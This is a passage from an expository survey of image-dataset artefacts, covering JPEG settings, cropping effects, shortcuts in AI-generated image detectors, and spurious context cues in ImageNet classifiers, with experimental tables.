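Both values of V are small, and part of each is due to chance, because even randomly assigned settings would not be spread perfectly evenly across classes. If there are fewer settings than classes, random assignment would give a V of about √(999 / 1,281,167), or 0.028, for ImageNet and 0.039 for the larger collection. Subtracting the squares of these chance values from the squares of the observed ones, then taking square roots, leaves about 0.038 and 0.054. The link between JPEG settings and classes is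 therefore real but weak, and some of the difference between the two collections comes from the number of classes. The collections also differ in size and content, so comparing models trained on them cannot isolate the effect of JPEG settings.

Stojnić and colleagues therefore made versions of ImageNet in which they controlled the link between JPEG settings and class. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each class. Each image got its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise a random one. At p = 0%, the setting is unrelated to the class, and at p = 100%, the class fully determines it. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version.

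As p rose, the features became better at predicting JPEG settings, and processing interfered more with the model's predictions. The features also became better at predicting the amount of resizing, the camera's maker and the aperture, although only JPEG settings had been tied to the classes, apparently because the network had learned to keep fine pixel detail in general. Accuracy rose on validation images with the same link as the training images, and fell noticeably on the original validation images only when the link was strong. The trends were the same for two sizes of vision transformer, and when the experiment used resizing instead of JPEG compression.

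In this experiment V roughly equals p, so the natural link in ImageNet corresponds to a p of about 4%. Stojnić and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of accuracy from weak links. JPEG settings are therefore unlikely to cause many of the errors that ImageNet models make on ordinary pictures.

Camera settings can have a similar effect on models that learn from captions. Stojnić and colleagues took about 40 million captioned web images that included camera information and sorted them into 6,238 topics. Pictures of football, for example, had longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then trained models on three sets of 6.4 million images in which the link between topics and camera settings, measured by V, differed in strength. V was 0.396 in the strongest set, 0.255 in the natural sample and 0.166 in the weakest set. Training on the strongest set consistently produced the most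 distraction, and training on the weakest tended to produce the least. The metadata prediction results were less clear.

### Is a correlation necessary?

At p = 0, the ResNet-50 predicted JPEG settings at close to chance, and less well than a model trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that the link between class and JPEG settings in the original data matters. But at p = 0 the training data also included pictures of every class with all 22 settings, which could explain both results by teaching the model to ignore the settings.

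They also trained models on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and compressed every picture the same way. Nothing obvious linked processing to the classes, but the models were about as sensitive to processing as those trained on the original ImageNet. Their features predicted JPEG settings 29.9% of the time and resizing 61.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduces processing traces from its training photographs, along with the links between those traces and the subject. Alternatively, a model may stay sensitive to processing unless training discourages this. Training on generated pictures with random compression would help separate the two explanations.

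Either explanation could account for the differences between groups of encoders. Self-supervised methods use no labels, and they often change the colours of training pictures, blur them or turn them grey, which makes faint traces less reliable. To separate these causes, Ramos and colleagues trained a vision-language encoder with and without such changes. The changes greatly reduced both how well the encoder could predict processing and how much processing affected its object recognition. They had a smaller and less consistent effect on predicting camera settings. Such changes cannot fully explain the differences, because SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, was trained without them and still represents JPEG settings less strongly than others do.

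### Making encoders less sensitive

Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. The first added random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey during training. The second added a linear layer to the finished network. To train this layer, they alternated between training a classifier to predict JPEG settings from the layer's output and adjusting the layer so that the classifier could not tell the settings apart. The adjustment also kept each feature vector close to the original and pushed apart the vectors of pictures with the same settings.

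| Remedy | Object recognition | JPEG settings predicted | Camera maker predicted | Distraction, JPEG | Distraction, resizing | Distraction, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 points | 4.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Picture changes in training | 77.3% | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

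Without a remedy, this model's accuracy differed by only 2.7 points between the most helpful and the most misleading arrangement of JPEG settings. Both remedies reduced this difference. The added layer also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras, although it had learned only from JPEG settings. Stojnić and colleagues say their remedies do not sacrifice performance. That fits their results for several large pretrained encoders with the added layer, but this ResNet-50 lost 0.9 to 1.7 points in object recognition.

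With the picture changes, the ResNet-50's accuracy also rose on unusual versions of ImageNet, from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on artworks and other renditions. This is weak evidence that processing traces had been reducing the model's accuracy, because training with altered colours would probably help it to recognise a pencil drawing even if they had not.

### Detectors that learned the file format

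The clearest harm from file processing is in detectors of AI-generated images. GenImage, a widely used dataset for training them, takes its real pictures from ImageNet and its generated ones from eight image generators. Most of the generators received ImageNet class names as prompts, so that both halves would show similar subjects. But the real pictures are JPEG files, mostly saved at quality 96, and the generated ones are PNG files, a format that loses no detail. A detector can therefore separate the two halves by looking for traces of JPEG compression.

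In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors did this by compressing generated test pictures as JPEGs. ResNet-50 detectors then mistook many of them for real ones, even at a quality of 95. Compression might have erased the traces that generators leave, so the researchers also compressed real photographs of faces that had been in PNG format. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney recognised 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs as real, compared with 94.8% at a quality of 95 and 100% at a quality of 60. The photographs had no generator traces to lose, so the detector must have treated compression itself as a sign of a real picture.

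Image size was a second shortcut, because each generator produces pictures of a fixed size while ImageNet photographs vary. Detectors made more mistakes on real photographs about the same size as the generated pictures they had trained on. A detector for BigGAN, which makes pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, recognised most real photographs as real but had trouble with very small ones.

Grommelt and colleagues then removed the differences from the training data. They used only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and compressed the generated pictures to match. In a second experiment, they also matched the sizes and the number of pictures in each class. The table gives average accuracy across generators, most of which were absent from the detector's training data. Guessing would score 50%.

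| Detector and test pictures | Original training data | Corrected training data | What they corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, JPEG quality 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% | Compression |
| ResNet-50, JPEG quality 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% | Compression |
| ResNet-50, JPEG quality 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% | Compression |
| ResNet-50, no extra compression of photographs | 71.7% | 82.7% | Compression and size |
| Swin-T, no extra compression of photographs | 74.1% | 85.8% | Compression and size |

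Detectors trained on the original data were little better than guessing when the test pictures were compressed, as most pictures on social media are. The gains of about 11 points in the last two rows came with less than a quarter of the original training pictures. The original detectors could still use the difference in file format in those rows, so an easier test does not explain the gains.

Some scores improved, but detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, a generator whose pictures are the same size as Stable Diffusion's. Their earlier success on Wukong had probably depended partly on size.

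It is less obvious why the JPEG shortcut did not help detectors with new generators, since all eight parts of GenImage have the same difference in format. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that diffusion models, the most common type of generator, imitate the JPEG traces in their training pictures. A detector might then learn to tell real JPEG traces from one generator's imitation, which would help little with another generator. Stojnić and colleagues' results with Stable Diffusion pictures are consistent with such imitation.

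Later work on detectors accounted for this problem. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed real photographs, and finds that some leading detectors are less consistent across the two than its own method. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests detectors on a corrected sample of GenImage, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated pictures at similar JPEG qualities. It also uses a collection of uncompressed real and generated pictures.

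Stojnić and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to processing can be useful, because attention to fine pixel detail helps a model detect generated pictures. A nearest-neighbour classifier detected them with an average accuracy of 57.3% when it used features from a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, and did noticeably better with features from models trained on images whose JPEG settings were strongly linked to their class. But their test follows one by Ojha and colleagues, whose dataset, according to Grommelt and colleagues, pairs JPEG photographs with PNG generated pictures. A model that recognises JPEG compression well would have an advantage on such a test even if it had learned nothing about generators, so the result needs repeating on pictures with matched formats.

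## What does cropping teach a model?

Photographers and sellers usually framed or cropped ImageNet's pictures so that the object is large and near the middle. During training, a program cuts a random rectangle out of each picture and enlarges it. This makes marks near the edges rarer, but a crop can also miss the object and still carry its label.

### Objects in the middle

The standard procedure for testing a model resizes each picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels long, then keeps only the central 224 by 224 pixels. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues explain in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) that this works because photographers tend to put important things in the centre.

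In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) examined how much the choice of region matters for six models, from AlexNet to CLIP. They resized each picture to 36 sizes. At each size they cut out nine squares of 224 by 224 pixels, centred on the cells of a three-by-three grid, which gave 324 versions of the picture. They counted a picture as solved if the model classified at least one version correctly. By this measure, ResNet-50's score on ImageNet rose from 75.75% to 96.78%, and AlexNet's from 56.16% to 90.03%.

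Nobody could reach these scores in practice, because picking the successful version requires knowing the answer. The measure also counts lucky guesses. Taesiri and colleagues put the score for random guessing at 32.4%, but a model's wrong answers are not random. If its answers for a terrier vary among ten breeds, the right one will probably come up at least once in 324 attempts.

The same experiment is more informative about position. The researchers scored each of the nine places in the grid separately, and the centre did best in every collection they tested. For ResNet-50, the centre beat the worst place by only about 1 to 5 points on ImageNet and its sketch and artwork variants. The gap was about 25 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because models misclassify them, and about 23 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints.

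The measure understates how central the objects are, so the small gap on ImageNet doesn't mean that its objects are spread evenly over the picture. When the researchers shrank a picture enough, even a square centred near its corner took in the whole picture, with black padding around it. A large object also extends into several cells. The measure is still useful for comparing one collection with another.

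Central framing can distort results on harder test sets such as ImageNet-A. Enlarging its images and keeping only the middle raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. For ViT-B/32, a transformer trained on ImageNet, zooming to the centre gave 24.69% accuracy, slightly more than the 24.1% that Taesiri and colleagues quote for a transformer trained to be robust. A better score on ImageNet-A may come partly from looking at the middle of the image rather than from recognising unusual objects.

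CLIP, by contrast, lost accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet whether the researchers zoomed in or out from the standard size. They suggest that CLIP may pick out the relevant region without help, or that it needs some background and has trouble with tightly cropped objects.

*Corner Cases* (2025) calculates scores for centre and size bias in every ImageNet class. *ForAug* (2025) tests models by placing the object in each cell of a three-by-three grid and comparing accuracy there with accuracy in the centre. It also trains models on pictures that combine objects with different backgrounds and control where the objects appear. This training significantly reduced the models' preference for the centre, which suggests that the preference comes at least partly from the framing of the training pictures. These results concern models trained on ImageNet and may not apply to encoders trained on billions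 of web images, given that CLIP responds differently to zooming.

### How a random crop works

Training usually replaces the fixed central square with a new random crop each time the model sees a picture. PyTorch's *RandomResizedCrop*, a function in a widely used programming library, does this in four steps:

1. Choose an area at random, between 8% and 100% of the picture.
2. Choose a ratio of width to height, between 3:4 and 4:3.
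3. Choose a random position at which a rectangle of this shape fits inside the picture.
4. Resize the rectangle to a fixed size, typically 224 by 224 pixels.

A square crop covering 25% of a 400 by 350 pixel picture measures about 187 by 187 pixels. The program enlarges it to 224 by 224, so anything inside it looks bigger.

How often a mark survives this procedure depends on where it is. Take a square picture with sides of length 1 and a square crop with side s, so that the area of the crop is s². The left edge of the crop can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 − s, and so can the top edge. A crop with s of at least 0.5 always contains the centre of the picture. For smaller crops, the chance is s / (1 − s) in each direction, so:

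P(centre survives) = (s / (1 − s))²

Now take a point near a corner, 0.05 from both edges. The crop contains it only if it starts within 0.05 of each edge:

P(corner point survives) = (0.05 / (1 − s))², or 1 if s is at least 0.95

A crop covering a quarter of the area has an s of 0.5 and always contains the centre, but it contains the corner point only 1% of the time. The figures below are averages over all crop areas from 8% to 100%. The last column shows whether the standard test crop, which cuts 6.25% off each side of a square picture, includes the mark.

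| Mark | Random crops that contain it | In the test crop? |
|---|---|---|
| Point in the centre | 91% | Yes |
| Thin line across the middle, at least in part | 94% | Yes |
| Border 5% wide on all sides, at least in part | 65% | No |
| Point 5% of the width from both edges of a corner | 19% | No |

Over 90 passes through the training set, the crops would include the central point about 82 times and the corner point about 17 times. This is a reason to expect models to learn a watermark like the one across the cartons more readily than a tag in the corner. The central mark also appears in many small crops that show only part of the object, which leave the model with less other evidence for the label. More than half of the crops that contain the corner point cover over 90% of the picture, so they usually show the object too.

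However, a corner tag that survives cropping is as informative as it was before. If a tag is 500 times as common in one class as in any other, and cropping removes it equally often from every class, it is still 500 times as common in that class's crops. A model that trains for long enough could learn to give it the same weight as a tag in the centre. An experiment could measure how much the difference in exposure matters by training identical networks on the same pictures, with the mark in the centre for one network and in the corner for the other.

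The last column of the table points to a separate problem. During training, a model may learn a shortcut from a narrow border or corner tag that the test procedure later crops out. The shortcut would then neither raise the usual accuracy score nor be detectable from it, but it could still affect someone who gives the model whole pictures.

### When the crop misses the object

A random crop keeps the picture's label even if it leaves out the labelled object. In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) took 100 random crops of each validation image and found that 8% of the crops did not touch any of the boxes drawn around the labelled objects. If the training images are similar, a model trains on about 100,000 such crops in each pass through the data.

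Random crops miss the object mainly when it is small or off-centre. A centred object that fills 35.8% of a square picture, the ImageNet average, leaves margins of about 20% of the picture's width. The smallest square crop is 28% as wide as the picture, so it cannot fit inside a margin.

The researchers also measured intersection over union, which divides the area the crop and the box share by the total area they cover. It exceeded 50% for only 23.5% of the crops. A lower score does not mean that the object was hard to recognise, because even a crop that kept the entire picture would score just 35.8% for an object of average size.

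A crop that leaves out the labelled object can teach the model to associate the label with the surroundings. In one of Yun and colleagues' examples, a picture labelled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence. If the crop contains only the barn, training still teaches the model to predict "ox".

To correct this, the researchers used EfficientNet-L2, a large model trained on extra data, to estimate which classes appear in each part of a picture. They combined the estimates within each crop into a new label, which could include several classes. They then trained ResNet-50 with different versions of these labels.

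| Labels used to train ResNet-50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ImageNet label | 77.5% |
| One class for the whole picture, from EfficientNet-L2 | 77.5% |
| Several classes for the whole picture | 78.5% |
| One class for each crop | 78.4% |
| Several classes for each crop | 78.9% |

The second row shows that replacing the original labels with labels from a stronger model, one class per picture, did not change accuracy. With one class per crop, accuracy rose by 0.9 points, so labels that don't match the crop do lower accuracy slightly. The new labels may also contain old associations. The stronger model, EfficientNet-L2, had also learned ImageNet's classes from single labels, so it could label an empty barn "ox" if it had learned that shortcut.

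### Objects look larger in training

Random crops also change how large objects appear. In the notation above, a crop with side s enlarges its contents by a factor of 1/s compared with the whole picture at 224 pixels. The test procedure scales the whole picture to 256 pixels before it removes the edges. For a square picture, the size of an object at test time relative to its size in training is:

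test size / training size = s × 256 / 224

If the training crop is half as wide as the picture, the object looks 57% as large at test time as in training. Touvron and colleagues calculate that, with the usual settings, objects look about 80% as large on average. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) describes the same mismatch by area, with the average training crop covering 54% of the picture and the test crop covering about 77% of a square picture.

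Convolutional networks have to learn from examples to recognise objects at different sizes. Touvron and colleagues tested whether matching object sizes between training and testing would help. They took a ResNet-50 trained on crops of 224 by 224 pixels and gave it the same central part of each test picture at different sizes.

| Width of test crop | 128 pixels | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
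| Accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 76.6% |

Accuracy was highest at 288 pixels, close to the 280 pixels that would make up for an average ratio of 0.80 (224 / 0.80 = 280). Larger pictures also show more detail, which could explain part of the gain. But extra detail cannot be the whole explanation, because training at 160 pixels gave better results on 224-pixel test crops than training at 224 pixels did, even though the network saw less detail in training.

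Adjusting the last layers of the network to the new size as well raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 79.8% at 320 pixels. A follow-up paper on the EfficientNet family, *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2020), reports that the improvement also holds on ImageNetV2 and with the corrected labels of Beyer and colleagues.

The size mismatch shows that a model can learn habits from the way engineers prepare the pictures, even when those habits aren't tied to any one label. It is not a dataset artefact in the sense used so far, because engineers crop every class the same way.

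### Which classes lose accuracy

Cropping can affect classes very differently. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compared models trained with random crops to models trained with a fixed central crop. On average, 12.3% of classes did worse with random crops. "Cassette player" lost 22 points and "academic gown" nearly 14. The researchers saw no pattern in the names of the affected classes.

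In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50 models with minimum crop sizes from the usual 8% of the picture up to 100%, which means almost no cropping. They left out animals, whose labels are especially unreliable, and sorted the models' confusions between the most affected classes and other classes into four types.

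| Type of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar kinds of object | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Two names for nearly the same thing | 16% | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

A crop can create a shortcut when it leaves out the labelled object. For example, a small crop of a picture labelled "academic gown" may contain only the mortarboard, the flat cap that graduates wear with a gown. The model then learns to answer "academic gown" when it sees a mortarboard, and it may give that answer for a picture of a mortarboard alone.

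Cropping causes a similar problem with cars and wheels. Kisel and colleagues point out that almost every car has wheels, though a wheel can exist without a car. A small crop of a car can look just like a picture from the class "car wheel" but still have the car's label. Training on these crops makes the model less accurate on the wheel class.

Many of the apparent losses come from ImageNet's labels. In the 50 classes that lost most, average accuracy fell by about 5 points on the original labels, but by only 1 point when any of Beyer and colleagues' corrected labels counted as right. For "barn spider", accuracy fell from 63% to 47% on the original label, while accuracy on the corrected labels was highest with the strongest cropping. Chance also contributes, because Kirichenko and colleagues compared the usual setting with whichever setting worked best for each class. This measure can never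 show a gain, and with 50 validation pictures per class, one picture changes a class's accuracy by 2 points.

The car and wheel example suggests changing the crops for the class that models wrongly predict, rather than for the class that loses accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues had earlier turned off random cropping for the classes that lost accuracy, which did not help. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder cropping for the 50 classes that models wrongly predicted more often as cropping became stronger.

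| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8% of the picture, all classes | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| At least 60% of the picture, all classes | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No random crops for classes that lose accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder crops for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Turning off cropping for the affected classes sharply lowered their accuracy, to 43.0%. This fits the explanation, because car pictures would still produce close-ups of wheels, while the wheel class would no longer supply random close-ups of its own. Using milder crops for the classes they were confused with recovered about 2.4 points in the affected classes and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. The researchers found similar effects in a vision transformer. *A data-centric approach to class-specific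 bias in image data augmentation* (2024) also found that stronger cropping eventually hurt some classes badly in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, and in CIFAR.

### Learning from crops without labels

Contrastive learning, a common way to train encoders without labels, depends even more on cropping. The program takes two random crops of one picture and trains the network to give them similar feature vectors, while keeping crops of different pictures apart. If x and x⁺ are two crops of the same picture and the x⁻ are crops of other pictures, the loss is:

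−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here f is the network's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when x is much more similar to x⁺ than to any x⁻.

Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that training a network to represent two crops of an image alike works well on ImageNet because its pictures usually show one object in the middle. Both crops then tend to show parts of the same thing. In a picture of a living room, one crop might show a chair and the other a table, and the loss would still push the network to represent them alike.

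To test this, they trained MoCo v2, a contrastive method, on three sets of about 118,000 pictures each: whole scenes from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs; single objects cropped from those scenes; and a random tenth of ImageNet. They then trained a linear probe to recognise objects in Pascal VOC, using both whole pictures and pictures cropped to one object. The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when the probe ranks pictures with an object above those without it.

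| Training pictures | Whole pictures | Single objects |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Objects cut out of the scenes | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 |

The network trained on whole scenes did best on whole pictures, where it could use information about which things appear together. It did worst on single objects, which it had to tell apart from the things that appear with them.

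Training on cut-out objects could also help simply because the test pictures were cut out in the same way. Purushwalkam and Gupta checked this by testing on whole pictures that contained either a table or a chair but not both. The network trained on cut-out objects still did better, which supports their argument, but the advantage was small (74.9 against 73.6).

Cropping teaches these networks to handle partly hidden objects. On a measure of how consistently individual neurons respond to such objects, MoCo v2 scored 84.2% and a supervised network 80.9%, both trained on ImageNet. MoCo v2 did better because it had trained on crops that showed incomplete objects. It was less consistent than the supervised network when the viewpoint changed (85.2% against 89.5%), because two crops of one photograph always show the object from the same side.

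### Does cropping remove more artefacts than it creates?

Random cropping clearly improves overall accuracy. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment, lowering the minimum crop from 60% to 8% of the picture raised it by 2.1 points. Some classes lost accuracy, but much of that loss disappeared with better labels. However, validation accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model relies on artefacts.

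Kirichenko and colleagues cite a study by Shah and colleagues, which found that standard changes to training pictures made models rely more on spurious features. They also cite Hermann and colleagues, who found that smaller crops made models rely more on texture, perhaps because a small crop can show an animal's fur without its outline.

The effect of random cropping probably depends on what the artefact is and where it appears. Random crops make a small tag in the corner appear less often and the exact position of a template less reliable. They do little against a watermark across the middle, and they can strengthen the influence of a neighbouring object large enough to fill a crop by itself, such as the bare chest in a picture labelled "swimming trunks".

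## When do other objects in the picture stand in for the labelled one?

A bare chest often appears with swimming trunks, so a model that uses the chest as evidence of trunks will often be right. This becomes a problem when the chest alone is enough, so that the model answers "swimming trunks" for a picture that shows a chest and no trunks. Searches have found cues that seem able to replace the labelled object in this way in more than a fifth of ImageNet's classes.

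### Helpful context and harmful cues

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes spurious features, which a classifier uses as evidence for a class, from harmful ones, which are enough on their own to make it choose that class. For example, a bird feeder is a harmful feature for "hummingbird" if the classifier chooses that class for a picture of a feeder with no bird.

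Four kinds of picture help to tell the two apart:

| Picture | What the answer "hummingbird" would mean |
|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | Nothing certain, because either could have produced it |
| Hummingbird without a feeder | The model can recognise the bird without the cue |
| Feeder without a bird | The cue replaces the object |
| Bee at a feeder | The cue overrides another object that has its own class |

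Most pictures in ImageNet's validation set contain the labelled object, so few show a feeder without a hummingbird. A model can therefore label every empty feeder a hummingbird without losing validation accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues call this a spurious class extension, because the model extends the label to pictures that don't contain the class object.

An object that stands in for the labelled one is different from a shared feature, which appears in two classes but more often in one of them. For example, jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but are more common in those of fireboats. A model that associates the jets with fireboats will mislabel some fountains, which lowers its test accuracy.

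### Splitting a logit into components

Neuhaus and colleagues look for harmful cues using neural PCA, which breaks a class's logit into parts that people can inspect. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data varies most. Here the data are the features of the class's training pictures, weighted by how much each feature matters to that class.

Let φ(x) be the feature vector of picture x just before the logits, and wₖ the weights that the last layer uses for class k. Multiplying them entry by entry gives a new vector:

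ψₖ(x) = wₖ ⊙ φ(x)

The entries of ψₖ(x) are the contributions of single neurons, and they add up to the class's logit, apart from a constant bₖ. The researchers subtract the class average ψ̄ₖ and run PCA on the differences. This gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1. The contribution of direction l to the logit is:

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × ((ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ) · vₗ)

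The complete logit is then:

fₖ(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + (average logit of the class's training pictures)

In a small invented example, a network has two neurons and a feeder direction of (0.6, 0.8), whose entries sum to 1.4. If a picture lies 3 units further along this direction than the average hummingbird picture, the feeder adds 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 to the "hummingbird" logit.

The last layer computes each logit as a sum, so a strong cue can make up for a missing object. A feeder can raise the hummingbird logit even when no bird is present. Suppose the average logit for hummingbird pictures is 10, an empty feeder adds 4.2, and the absence of the bird subtracts 6. The result is 8.2, and the model predicts "hummingbird" unless another class scores higher.

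### How people label the components

A network with 2,048 neurons before the logits has 2,048 components per class, far too many to inspect. Neuhaus and colleagues take the 128 with the largest variance and generate a picture for each, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels, within a fixed limit, to make αₗ as large as possible. They keep the ten components whose pictures get the highest probability for the class. If a generated picture shows a feeder and no hummingbird, but the network still assigns a high probability to "hummingbird", the feeder is probably a harmful cue.

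Like the visual counterfactuals of green apples and sharks, this works only with a network trained to resist adversarial examples. For each component, a machine-learning researcher looked at the generated picture, the five training pictures with the highest αₗ, and heat maps of the regions behind these values. The researcher marked a component as spurious if three things held:

- The generated picture mainly showed something other than the labelled object.
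- The five training pictures consistently showed the same thing.
- The heat maps mostly highlighted regions away from the labelled object.

Reviewing one class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 took about 13 hours. A second person checked the 337 components marked as spurious and removed those on which the two reviewers disagreed, which left 322 components in 233 classes.

Singla and Feizi earlier searched single neurons and found more spurious features, but their weaker standard did not require the cue to work alone. They also missed the bird feeder because the five neurons they examined for "hummingbird" responded to similar pictures. PCA components are perpendicular, so they overlap less.

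The choice of network might still bias the result. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, Moayeri (2022) found signs that ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks use the background more than ordinary ResNets do. A cue found in such a network therefore needs to be tested on other networks.

### Pictures with the cue and without the object

For that test, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs, which avoid the odd edges and blank patches left by cutting an object out. They sorted the 9 million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by αₗ, with the strongest cues first. They kept a picture if two people agreed that it showed the cue but not the labelled object, and if at least two of four classifiers still predicted the class. The classifiers were the attack-resistant ResNet-50 and three ordinary ImageNet models.

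Spurious ImageNet has 75 pictures for each of 100 classes, all showing a cue associated with the class but not the object itself. For each class, the score is the AUC for separating these pictures from validation pictures of the real object, using the probability the model gives the class. A model that ignored the cue should reach 1.0. The overall score is the average over the 100 classes.

The attack-resistant ResNet-50 scored only 0.630, compared with 0.851 for an ordinary one. VOLO-D5, a large transformer, scored 0.882, the highest of the models trained on ImageNet alone. All these models date from 2022 or earlier.

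Such scores are a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary photographs, because the researchers selected pictures on which some models fail. This also puts the four models used for the selection at a disadvantage. ConvNeXt-B, one of the four, scored 0.802, lower than the ordinary ResNet-50, although ConvNeXt-B is more accurate on ImageNet.

A small check using photographs chosen without a model gave similar results. The researchers collected ten photographs each of feeders without hummingbirds, buildings or canals without gondolas, and American flags without flagpoles. The attack-resistant ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the buildings or canals "gondola", and seven of the flags "flagpole". The failures are therefore easy to find, but the check doesn't give a reliable rate, because it used only ten photographs per cue and a network that relies heavily on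 such cues.

A model can also have a high AUC and still make many errors. For "quill", a large ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 0.93, yet it labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting without a quill as "quill". Its AUC was high because it usually gave pictures of real quills even higher probabilities.

### From bird feeders to water jets

A feeder is visible in about 15% of the training pictures for the "hummingbird" class, and part of one in another 15%. Hummingbird feeders imitate red flowers, and classifiers also labelled red flowers alone as "hummingbird". In two of the pictures, bees sat on the feeder, and all four classifiers still gave the label "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

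Graffiti was enough to produce the label "freight car", wherever it had been sprayed. Eucalyptus and similar plants were enough to produce "koala", even in a picture with a grasshopper, which is also an ImageNet class.

An American flag can lead a model to predict "flagpole", and a shop front can lead it to predict "bookshop". The attack-resistant ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.279 for flagpoles and 0.332 for bookshops, so it usually gave the label a higher probability in images without the object than in images with it.

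The classifiers mislabelled many fountains with a water jet as fireboats. The fountain is in full view and the jet is part of it, so this cue changed the answer from right to wrong.

Anders and colleagues describe two similar cases, mannequin heads in "stole" and male upper bodies in "swimming trunks". The mannequins probably come from shops that display scarves on them, so they are an accident of how people gathered the pictures. Men in swimming trunks are usually bare-chested, so that cue would help the model classify far more new photographs. To test whether either cue is harmful in the sense used here, one could show the model a mannequin head without a scarf or a shirtless man in jeans.

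Models rely on other objects in the picture when they recognise white sharks by a diving cage or mistake a peafowl for a fire truck. With the peafowl, as with the bee on the feeder, the cue overrides an object that is visible.

### What ImageNet-21k changes

ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it encourages a model to distinguish a feeder from the bird that visits it. Neuhaus and colleagues compared networks trained only on the 1,000 classes, networks trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes, and networks trained only on ImageNet-21k. The table gives the average AUC.

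| Network | 1,000 classes only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| DeiT3-S | 0.851 | 0.845 | – |
| BEiTv2-L | – | 0.921 | 0.951 |
| Swin-B | – | 0.877 | 0.808 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped the three large or medium-sized networks in the first rows, but not the small DeiT3-S. Fine-tuning usually removed part of the benefit. Neuhaus and colleagues' own figures for the Swin networks rise instead, from 0.808 to 0.877 for Swin-B and from 0.820 to 0.898 for Swin-L, although they write that these networks also lost part of the benefit.

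Some of the loss may come from the change of labels alone. A network with 21,000 classes can assign an empty feeder to "bird feeder", which leaves less probability for "hummingbird". Fine-tuning removes the "bird feeder" class. But extra labels don't fully solve the problem, because networks trained on ImageNet-21k still have a low AUC for flagpoles, even though that dataset has separate classes for "flag" and "flagpole".

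More data from other sources gave similar results. A CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B and fine-tuned on ImageNet had a mean AUC of 0.912, and the very large EVA-G reached 0.919. Models that average above 0.9 can still do poorly on some classes. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuning, a model's AUC could be as low as 0.5 for classes such as "bakery", "flagpole", "wing" and "pole".

### Swapping the background

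Photographs from the web differ in many ways besides the cue. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, gained more control by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Their test set, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet classes into nine broad categories (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test pictures in each.

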